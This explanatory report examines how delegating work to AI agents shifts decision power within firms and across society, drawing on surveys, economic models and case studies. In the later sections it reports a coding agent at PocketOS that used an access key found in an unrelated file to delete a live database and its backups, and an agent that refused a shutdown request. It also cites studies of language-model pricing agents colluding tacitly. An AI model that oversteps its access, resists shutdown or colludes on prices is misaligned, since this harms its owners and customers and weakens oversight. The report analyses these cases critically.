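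A survey by the technology site VentureBeat suggests that many more firms became cautious in the summer of 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said in July that their firm let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

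The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with such agents. If July's group was about the same size, the 19-point fall has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so it is probably too large to be due to chance. The larger problem is that VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, and August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI. The fall also appears among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%. But between the two surveys, the share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59%. Firms rarely adopt software that fast, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways too.

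The 56% also combines two answers. In August, 32% already exempted certain low-risk agents or changes from review, and 24% were working towards it. The total could fall just because some firms dropped their plans, even if no firm took authority away from an agent. The survey is therefore better evidence that firms hesitate to delegate authority than that they take it back.

They had reason to hesitate, since 61% of respondents whose firms test AI before release said that in the past year an agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. By contrast, individual Claude Code users turn on auto-approve more often as they gain experience. This may be because a manager who answers for an outage is more cautious than a programmer who wants to finish a task.

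### Practice, retained staff and exit plans

Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Experts called for it after the Polish study, according to The Decoder, and *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as the simplest remedy in principle. It is harder to say how much practice a person needs. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if a firm fixes the share *p* of work that the AI handles, long-run skill is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). The table compares fast forgetting with forgetting twenty times weaker.

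| Share of orders the AI handles | Buyer's skill, Δ = 2 | Buyer's skill, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.71 |

If the buyer forgets slowly, she can hand over four fifths of her orders and keep most of her skill, but if she forgets fast, she will keep very little. The pump maker can find out how fast she forgets only by testing her without AI from time to time. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell while they were still doing unassisted procedures, so occasional work without AI may not be enough to preserve her skill.

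Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. At the purchasing desk, the orders on which the buyer records her own choice first, to test the agent's real authority, could also serve as practice. But if the firm used only cheap orders for this, such as cartons, she might still get worse at choosing expensive items such as motors.

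Tests without AI may also encourage people to do their own practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those linked to two elite contests. One explanation is that people who let AI do their practice for them lack the skill to qualify for such contests. The data are correlational, so the stronger programmers may instead have been better at learning from AI.

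Another option is to make delegation less convenient. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people used AI more when access cost them less, and that those who asked for its help did worse once it was gone. Huang and Vishnoi model this remedy as a charge on each delegated task. For the buyer with a skill of 0.6 and an AI with a skill of 0.8, a charge of 0.12 would return her to the high-skill side of the boundary, because it cancels the AI's advantage over her. But the charge is three times the loss from the AI's errors, and a firm that bought the agent to save money is unlikely to impose it. Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who cut back quickly whenever the AI does worse than they do, but this wouldn't help the buyer, since the AI does better work than she does throughout.

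Retaining staff worked for Klarna because its human agents were still answering customers. Staff who only watch an AI are less prepared to take the work back. In Athey and colleagues' model, employees put in less effort when the AI has the final say, so a firm could keep its buyer on the payroll for years and still lose most of what she knew. She will eventually leave, so the firm also has to train recruits. The fraction experiments suggest setting a recruit's assistant to give hints before answers.

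The firm needs an exit plan to deal with reorganised work and supplier dependence. The pump maker could export its order history, supplier notes and ranking rules every month in a form that other software can read, get an occasional quote from a rival vendor, and decide who would place orders by hand. It should also test the plan, which it could do by switching the agent off in a week when stocks are high, much as the diary study did with language models. If the buyer managed only 10 of the week's 20 orders, the firm would know that it needed a second buyer or larger reserves.

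An exit plan costs money every year and usually goes unused, so a firm that drops checks because last year's records showed few errors will be tempted to drop the plan too. A plan that relies on temporary buyers or a rival vendor also assumes that other customers won't need them in the same week. That assumption fails when one fault cuts off many firms at once, as the Cloudflare outage did.

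## How separate delegations add up

Separate firms can end up making similar decisions, just as they failed together in the Cloudflare outage. If thousands of purchasing agents slightly favour one kind of supplier, the combined effect may be large, even though each firm has delegated little and nobody chose that effect.

The size of the combined effect depends on how far the firms' decisions agree, because random errors largely cancel out in the total but a shared bias does not. Suppose that at each of 1,000 firms, AI advice shifts €1,000 of yearly orders from one of two rival suppliers to the other. If the shifts are random, one supplier typically gains about €32,000 overall. If they all favor the same supplier, it gains €1 million. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two firms' shifts, the typical gain is still about €318,000, because that weak correlation applies to about half a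 million pairs of firms.

The number of delegations doesn't reliably show how much decision power has built up, because separate decisions can come to agree. This can happen when one AI's output feeds the next, when many firms use the same model or similar ones, or when the delegated systems respond to one another.

### Chains of delegation

Delegated tasks already form a chain at the pump maker's purchasing desk. Suppose the agent chooses which of the sixty suppliers to ask, condenses their bids, ranks them and cuts the list to three, and the buyer then picks one. If each of the agent's four stages has an independent 10% chance of losing the best supplier, that supplier reaches the buyer in only 66% of purchases. In the other 34%, she misses the best supplier even if she judges the three perfectly.

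If one model does all four jobs, its mistakes may coincide. In the extreme case, it mistakenly drops the same suppliers at every stage, and the best supplier gets through 90% of the time. Shared errors improve the average purchase in this example, but they exclude the same suppliers each time, perhaps those that send scanned price lists. They also prevent the later stages from catching mistakes made in the earlier ones.

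Chains can also run through several companies. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind consider an agent A that delegates a task to B, which passes part of it to C. A may have no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal who C is. A then has to rely on B's account of what C did. The researchers suggest that B send A a signed report on C's work, and that a trusted third party certify how B checks such work. At the purchasing desk, the buyer would learn that a supplier had passed a credit check and that a third party had approved how her agent supervises such checks, but she would not see the check itself.

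They also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI, they argue, this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass from one agent to the next. For example, the buyer asks her agent to avoid late deliveries. Her agent asks another company's agent for low-risk suppliers, and that agent treats large companies as low-risk. A small local firm that has never delivered late drops off the list, although each instruction was reasonable.

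If the large supplier delivers late, the buyer has to answer for it because she signed the order. But she relied on her agent's list, and the agent relied on a rating from a company she may never have heard of. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without clearly assigned roles, such chains make it hard to establish who is morally or legally responsible. They propose splitting each job until someone can verify every part, giving each agent only the permissions its part requires, and having agents question ambiguous requests.

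The paper is a design proposal without experiments, so it can't show how often chains go wrong. Its first two remedies would not bring back the small supplier. Tight permissions would stop the rating agent from placing orders, but the supplier was lost without the agent placing one. A verifier might confirm that the agent had rated company size correctly. Questioning the request might help, if the agent noticed that "low-risk" was ambiguous. The buyer could measure the loss more directly by repeating the selection for one purchase a month, starting from all sixty suppliers.

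### One screening tool for many employers

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening tool, the chance can be as high as one in five. Good applicants get two wrongful rejections on average in both cases, but the shared tool can concentrate the rejections on the same people.

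A small overlap removes most of the protection. If the ten employers' tools all give the same result for a tenth of applicants and independent results for the rest, all ten will reject about one good applicant in fifty.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that it can also make hiring worse for employers, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own recruiters. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list. With separate recruiters, it gets a fresh opinion on who is best among those left.

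In a small example of the effect, three applicants are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. As a result, recruiters put the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
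|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 61.8 instead of 62.1.

The loss is tiny, though, and in this example it arises only if the algorithm puts the best applicant first between about 59% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off than recruiters did. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful range exists under fairly general conditions, but not that real hiring tools fall within it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there. The stronger worry is that the same people can be rejected everywhere even when average welfare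 stays high.

### How far different models agree

Employers can avoid relying on a single shared tool by buying from different vendors, but this helps only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. When more accurate models were wrong, they were more likely to agree, even if different companies had built them, so vendors' products may become less distinct as AI improves.

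They then simulated 20 firms filling the same job from a pool of real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If all 20 used one model, they would interview the same people and leave 75% without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview, far more than the 0.3% expected if each firm had independently picked applicants at random. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates whom any employer would have rejected.

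The results looked better for applicants once Kim and colleagues let each firm hire only one person. The firms filled the same number of jobs whether or not they shared a model. People who found work under a shared model got jobs they liked more, because the applicants it favoured received several offers and could choose. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person only about twice as likely to find work if the firms all used one model, compared with about seven times as likely if they chose at random.

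In newer models, much of the agreement comes from the second round of training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had models from ten providers choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. The share of applicants shut out rose from 5.6% before the second round of training to 17.3% after it. If each model's usual choice had been a coin toss, the share would have been about 1%.

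Some of this agreement is welcome, because the second round of training also made models pay more attention to qualifications. But the models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, even though the researchers varied age without changing qualifications. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after this training.

All ten were fairly small models that anyone can download, and all judged the same pair for the same job. Ten real employers would have different jobs and different rival applicants, so they would probably agree less.

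*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If half the events happened, two people who each guessed at random between 40% and 60% on every question would have errors correlated at about 0.99.

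### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Hiring tools can reach the same decisions without reacting to one another, but pricing software reacts to rivals all day. Several pricing programs together may therefore produce a result that none would produce alone, such as tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations, where self-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. Adoption isn't public, so for *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks, according to an article of the same name by two of the researchers, Clark and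 Ershov (2023). About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt may also differ from the rest, perhaps because they have better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They assumed that a decision at the brand's headquarters is unrelated to the quality of any one station's manager.

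Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by roughly 15% on average. But Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40%. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations with no rivals.

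Fast responses to price cuts could explain how margins rise. Suppose a price cut earns a station an extra €50 an hour until its rival matches it, then costs the station €10 an hour for the rest of a 24-hour day. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the cut gains €360. If it takes one hour, the cut loses €180, so a program that learns from results will stop trying such cuts. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that stations in two-station markets matched price cuts more quickly once both had adopted pricing programs. Margins there began to rise only about a year after adoption, which fits gradual learning.

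The evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred who had the software and couldn't tell whether rivals used the same program. If a brand's headquarters changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, the researchers would have attributed the effect of those changes to the software. Still, this is the clearest case of separate delegations adding up. Each owner delegated only one station's prices, and drivers paid more only where all the owners did.

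Competition law has trouble with such cases because it mostly targets communication between firms. Clark and Ershov note that adopting the software alone would be legal in most countries. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish a rival's price cut to keep prices high.

### Language models that buy and sell

A supplier may use a language model to write its bid, and the buyer may use another to rank the bids. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether this favours suppliers who use AI. They showed five models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which to recommend. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it 89% of the time and human raters chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for summaries of research papers (78% and 61%)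 and films (70% and 58%).

Only 13 people took part, so the human figures are rough, and the models are now old. Both descriptions were of the same product, so the models had little to judge except the writing. In a real purchase, a lower price might easily outweigh the writing.

If the effect persists in newer models, a small seal maker that writes its own bids will lose some orders to rivals that use AI, which gives it a reason to buy a writing tool. Once every supplier has one, orders will go to roughly the same suppliers as before, but every supplier will be paying for the tool. Laurito and colleagues call this kind of cost a "gate tax".

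Agents that bargain can move money from one side to the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate on behalf of buyers and sellers. Models differed widely in the deals they got, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it couldn't afford to negotiate with individually, which spreads both the gains and any systematic errors across many contracts. An agent that concedes 1% too much would cost the pump maker €40 on a €4,000 order, which nobody would notice, but it would cost a firm with €50 million of annual purchases €500,000 a year.

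A buyer's bargaining position also depends on being willing to walk away. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with human participants in the same market experiment. The agents often ignored the option of not trading. Some customer agents kept going to sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out, and some seller agents instructed to value efficiency traded at a loss. If a purchasing agent behaves like this, the firm's right to refuse a bad offer is worth little, because the agent won't use it.

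Records of completed sales might not reveal the problem. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace where agents both buy and sell, and counts a sale as complete once both sides confirm it. That confirmation does not show that the buyer received what the seller promised.

### Mixing vendors as a remedy

Having firms use different vendors' models, an obvious remedy for shared errors, would probably do little about the preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the 21,828 valid choices in Laurito and colleagues' data to test whether each model particularly favoured its own writing. The average advantage for a model's own writing was about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. A seal maker that writes its own bids would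 therefore gain little if the pump maker changed vendors.

The evidence from hiring suggests the opposite. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes a University of Maryland working paper in which screening models favoured résumés written by the same model over those written by people or competing models. Using different screening models would then at least spread the advantage among applicants who use different writing tools, though applicants who write their own résumés would still lose out.

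Mixing vendors can backfire when AI models set prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models run four competing firms for 200 rounds. The agents saw one another's past prices but could not communicate, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over normal competition, four of Gemini 72%, and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

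Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only the market with one copy of each model was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Adding Gemini made a market more collusive, because it opened with the highest price and the others followed. A rule that merely required firms to use different vendors could raise prices in some markets. Lee used each vendor's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking of the brands may not hold for stronger models.

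Other differences between agents seem to matter more than their brand. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran pricing experiments with DeepSeek's open models. The table shows how far two sellers' prices rose above the competitive level.

| The two sellers' agents | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both aiming for long-run profit | 22% |
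| One aims for long-run profit, the other for immediate profit | 10% |
| One has less data on past prices | 7% |
| One uses a larger model than the other | 21% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |

Collusion weakened when the agents had different goals, data or kinds of program, but not when they had different model sizes. Adding sellers eventually weakened it too. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents and 3% above it with five. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that the way a firm deploys a model can determine whether prices stay competitive. An authority that checked only which vendor each firm used would miss these factors.

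### Where influence cancels out

Pricing software can't collude across separate markets. A petrol station in Munich, for example, doesn't respond to prices in Hamburg. But the effects of a shared bias can still add up. If the same model slightly favours large suppliers in every market, large companies will gain in all of them.

People who can amend the AI's choices also help, but how much depends on the mechanism. When the AI's choices share a slant, each correction removes only its own share of the total. In the example of 1,000 firms that each move €1,000 of orders to the same supplier, if buyers at half the firms reversed the change, the supplier would still gain €500,000.

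A single independent decision can reduce harm much more when the harm requires everyone to act alike. If nine of the ten employers share a screening tool and the tenth makes mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant falls from 20% to 4%. With two independent employers, it falls to 0.8%. In German markets with two petrol stations, margins did not rise when only one station used the software.

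When a firm keeps making its own decisions, others receive most of the benefit. A station owner who keeps setting prices by hand holds down what drivers pay, but gives up the chance of a margin almost 40% higher. In the hiring example, a firm that keeps its own recruiters while its rival uses the algorithm hires people worth 61.4 on average, compared with 61.8 if it adopts the algorithm too. Firms therefore have little reason to stay independent for the sake of applicants or customers, and they can't see from their own records how closely their decisions match those of other firms. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators measure the similarity with standard tests across firms.

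## Who gains the decision power that workers lose

If AI purchasing agents at a thousand firms favour large suppliers, the buyers at those firms have lost some decision power, but it isn't obvious who has gained it. It could be the AI system, the company that trained the model, or the managers who brought in the agent. Some could go to other workers, who can use AI to settle questions they once had to take to a superior.

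### Four possible holders

The four are easiest to tell apart when they would choose differently. Suppose the pump maker's managers tell the agent to buy the cheapest seals, while the buyer prefers the most punctual supplier. The model's developer has trained it to favour suppliers with high credit ratings, and the model has also picked up an unintended preference for bids written by AI. Four bids arrive, and each is the best by one of these standards. The agent might pick any of them by mistake on a single order, but its choices over a few hundred orders would show whose preference prevails.

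| Possible holder | Bid that usually wins | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The cheapest | The winner changes when they rewrite the agent's instructions |
| Buyer | The most punctual | She can change the instructions or the order without asking anyone |
| Company that trained the model | The one with the highest credit rating | The firm's instructions make no difference, but retraining does |
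| AI system | The one written by AI | The preference survives new instructions and attempts to train it away |

The last two are hard to separate in practice. A company that trains a model controls one of its habits only if it knows about the habit and can remove it. Until then, the preference for AI-written bids decides which suppliers get orders without serving anybody's aims, since having real authority doesn't require wanting anything. Several parties can also share one decision. The training might rule out some suppliers, the managers might set the weight given to price, and the buyer might choose from the suppliers that remain.

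Few researchers have looked for evidence of this kind. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on people and AI at work, of which only 14 dealt with who holds decision authority. Economists have made more progress on who gains money.

### Who gains in Ide and Talamàs's model

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) compares AI that can work by itself with AI that can only assist. In its model, each person has a knowledge level *z* between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve alone. Each solved problem produces one unit of output. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, but each question takes a share *h* of the time needed for a whole task. Firms therefore give routine work to people who know less and keep experts for the problems those people can't solve. One expert can support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))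 workers with knowledge *z*, so she can support more workers if they know more.

All AI agents have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do routine work or give advice, while non-autonomous ones can only give advice. The table shows wages calculated from the model's equations for one of the paper's examples, where knowledge is spread evenly across the population and a question takes half as long as a task. The basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and the advanced AI 85%.

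| | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The most knowledgeable person gains from autonomous AI because she can put it to work under her. She can support about 3.5 basic agents. Each produces one unit of output with her help and costs 0.425 to rent, which is what it would produce alone. She keeps the remaining 0.575 per agent, or 2 in total. If the agents were better, she could support more of them, but each would cost more to rent, and for her the two effects cancel out exactly.

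In the model, the least knowledgeable person can't solve any problem alone, so her wage depends on who helps her. When basic autonomous AI arrives, the best experts switch to supervising AI agents, and she gets help from someone who can solve 53% of problems instead of 76%. If the AI can only advise, it has no other paid use, so its advice is free. She then keeps everything she produces with it, while the experts have to compete with the AI's advice.

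In the model, total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule that confined AI to advising would reduce both inequality and output. The predictions for advice-only AI fit a study, cited by Espinal Maya, in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 14% on average and by 34% among novices. For autonomous AI, Ide and Talamàs point to a study which found that job advertisements fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives after ChatGPT's release. This evidence is weaker because ChatGPT could not yet work by itself and other changes in the economy may explain the shift.

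The model measures pay, not authority. It also assumes that everyone can rent the same AI on the same terms, so it can't show whether the company that trained the AI gains power over its customers. But it suggests that autonomous AI might send the hard questions from many agents to a few experts, while AI that only advises might let a novice settle a problem without asking her superior. If she accepts whatever the AI recommends, she gains pay and independence from her boss, but the AI gains real authority over the answer.

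### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, such as allocating shifts, tracking working speed or setting targets. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition includes ordinary scheduling programs, so these figures overstate the use of AI.

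Firms were more cautious about decisions that could cut someone's pay or end their job. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% used software to sanction poor performance.

Of the managers who used these tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, and many reported more autonomy in making them. This suggests that managers gained decision power, but the survey asked only managers. A supervisor may feel freer because she no longer consults her own boss, or because her staff can no longer argue about the rota. But 27% reported trouble following the software's logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. These managers may have less authority than they think.

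Most software in use across the European Union helps managers rather than fully automating their decisions, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. *Between control and participation* (2024) also finds little scope for automating management in conventional firms compared with platforms. In the firms it covers, managers, engineers, data scientists and workers' representatives negotiate over a system's goals, the data it collects and how the firm uses the results.

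Such negotiation lets workers keep some decision power, because whoever helps set the goal influences every later decision, but it works only if the firm includes them. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from the trade union body TUAC, notes that 63% of firms said they consulted workers but that they mainly consulted managers. It also cites Nordic evidence that the software harms workers less where they have substantial influence over company decisions.

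### Fewer layers of management

Firms that adopt AI tend to become flatter. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) uses online résumés from more than 3,100 American public companies between 2016 and 2023. It infers each firm's ranks from the order in which people moved between jobs, and finds an average of ten layers, with fewer after companies adopted AI. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* likewise finds that firms investing in AI had a growing share of junior staff and shrinking shares of middle managers and senior staff. Most of this evidence predates AI agents.

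Alex Xi He, who worked on the workforce study, told TechTarget that AI helps people predict and decide, which gives entry-level workers more autonomy and reduces the need for middle managers. But the loss of middle managers alone doesn't show whether their decisions moved down to workers or up to executives. Suppose the pump maker once had a purchasing manager between the buyer and the managing director, then abolished the post. The buyer might now sign motor contracts herself, or the managing director might read the agent's reports and choose the motors. In Fortune (2026), the consultant Bret Greenstein describes something closer to the second outcome, in which chief executives "know things as fast as anyone in the team".

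Older technologies shifted some decisions to workers and others to managers. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, cites research by Bloom and colleagues in which information technology decentralised firms and communication technology centralised them. AI can help workers solve more problems alone, as a good database does, but it can also make it easier to ask the boss, as a telephone does. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* proposes that whether a technology centralises decisions depends on whether it does more to help managers supervise or to reduce their subordinates' need for supervision.

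Farach, who works at Microsoft, models what happens when AI takes over the routine part of supervision. Suppose each employee takes 10% of a manager's time, so she can manage ten people. If the decisions that still need a person take only 2% per employee, she can eventually manage up to 50. 1,000 workers would then need 20 managers instead of 100, and each manager would make the important decisions for five times as many people.

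The 2% is invented, and Farach also assumes the remaining share rather than measuring it. If that share falls to zero because AI makes the important decisions too, team size has no limit in the model. Managers who gain power by supervising more people may therefore be tempted to pass some of that power to the software.

Junior and non-technical staff have gained new work in some places. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said AI had taken over document review and freed junior colleagues for legal analysis and client meetings. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff began using its coding agent within a few months. But Ide and Talamàs also cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts became more distant from senior partners after AI took over work that had brought them into contact.

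These examples mostly concern what junior staff do, not what they may decide. With the same software, one firm might send the AI's recommendations to supervisors, who then instruct the staff, while another might let the staff act on the recommendations or reject them. At the pump maker, a warehouse worker who can ask the agent to find a substitute seal gains decision power only if the firm also lets him order the seal.

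### Agents that give people work

In 2026 some agents began hiring and directing people. The best-documented case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs, which tests AI, leased the premises and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports co-founder Lukas Petersson's claim that Andon's agents run businesses without any human decision-makers.

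The shop's first dismissal shows that this was not quite true. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, in breach of an attendance policy that Luna had written and then lost track of. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as calling it Luna's decision, but "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

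Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. If so, Luna had more real authority during the delay than at the dismissal, because during the delay it kept an employee whom a person would have fired. Andon Labs could have stepped in at any time, but it had a reason to wait because it was running an experiment.

The AI agent Luna probably has more authority over everyday matters. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna, states that the agent approved stock orders and changes to staff schedules without asking anyone, and reported broken tools to its human "Board". An AI's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but Andon's records of orders and schedules could confirm Luna's account.

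A worker can also lose decision power without anyone else being able to use it. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop was not authorised to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email. In an ordinary shop, the employee would have sold them the mugs at the till.

Other agents find workers through RentAHuman, a website where they post tasks such as checking whether a shop exists at a given address. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups by the platform's own count, but a reporter who spent two days on the site earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The agents usually act for a company or developer. If a developer tells an agent to have someone photograph a shop, the developer makes the main decision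 and the agent only finds the photographer. The agent has more authority if the developer asks for a market study and the agent decides that it needs photographs, who will take them, and how much to pay.

### When AI is an instrument of its owners

On one view, the AI's owner (including a firm that only rents its AI) gains the decision power in all these cases. The owner sets the goal, pays for the AI and can switch it off, so any power the AI seems to have is the owner's. This view holds when the owner understands what the system will do, can steer it, and can replace it.

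To understand the agent, the pump maker's managers need to predict which suppliers it will favour and notice when that changes. They don't need to know how a language model works inside. A firm can hire a lawyer without following every argument, and similarly, the quarter or so of managers who reported trouble following their software haven't necessarily lost control of it, but they depend more on being able to correct or replace it.

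Steering failed badly at PocketOS, which provides software for car-rental firms. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that the company's founder gave a coding agent a routine task in April 2026. The agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access key in an unrelated file and deleted the company's live database and its backups. The founder was still restoring service thirty hours later.

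The agent determined what happened, and the outcome plainly didn't serve its owner. But one accident shows only that the agent can be dangerous, just as a delivery van whose brakes fail is dangerous without gaining power over the firm. The agent would build up decision power only if its departures from the owner's wishes went uncorrected and affected many decisions or very important ones.

A refusal to obey can also look more significant than it is. Before a conference in June, Fortune's staff tested Vendo, an Andon agent that was buying supplies for the event. One of them asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. Petersson wondered aloud whether agents might someday have an instinct for self-preservation. But the request came from a user, and an agent that any user could shut down would be of little use to its owner. An agent that kept running after Andon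 Labs tried to stop it would be stronger evidence of power.

Replacing the model protects owners most, because it works even when they can't explain or correct a fault. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 survey by an investment firm, which found that most large companies were designing their software so that they could switch models easily. But the rest of a purchasing system is harder to replace, and a new model may have the same biases as the old one.

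Even where AI is only a tool, managers may not control it. If the company that trained the model changes how it behaves, and the pump maker can't reverse the change or afford to switch to another provider, the pump maker's managers have lost decision power to that company, not to the AI. If the managers keep control, the agent may do exactly what they want while the buyer has no more say over suppliers than before.

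## The argument that gradual delegation disempowers people

If the pump maker's managers control the purchasing agent, the buyer has lost influence, but other people still hold it. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, managers, owners, voters and officials could eventually lose their influence too, even if no AI tries to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea under this name, and most of the later debate responds to that version.

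### Five premises

The table sets out their argument in five premises, with an example of each at work and in society.

| Premise | At the pump maker | In society |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work | The firm treats its buyer well because it needs her | A government listens to the people whose work pays its taxes |
| 2. AI removes this dependence | The agent places the orders | Most tax comes from AI companies' profits |
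| 3. Competition punishes those who hold back | A rival drops its checks and cuts its prices | A country that restrains AI falls behind its rivals |
| 4. The economy, culture and the state weaken one another's checks on power | No equivalent | AI-written media change what voters ask of their government |
| 5. The loss may become permanent | Nobody remembers how to buy without the agent | People can no longer vote, strike or fight their way back |

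Evidence from workplaces can show whether AI replaces human work, whether competition forces firms to allow this, and whether a single firm can reverse the change. It can't show whether a government would neglect people it no longer needed, or whether people's loss of influence at work would spread to politics and culture.

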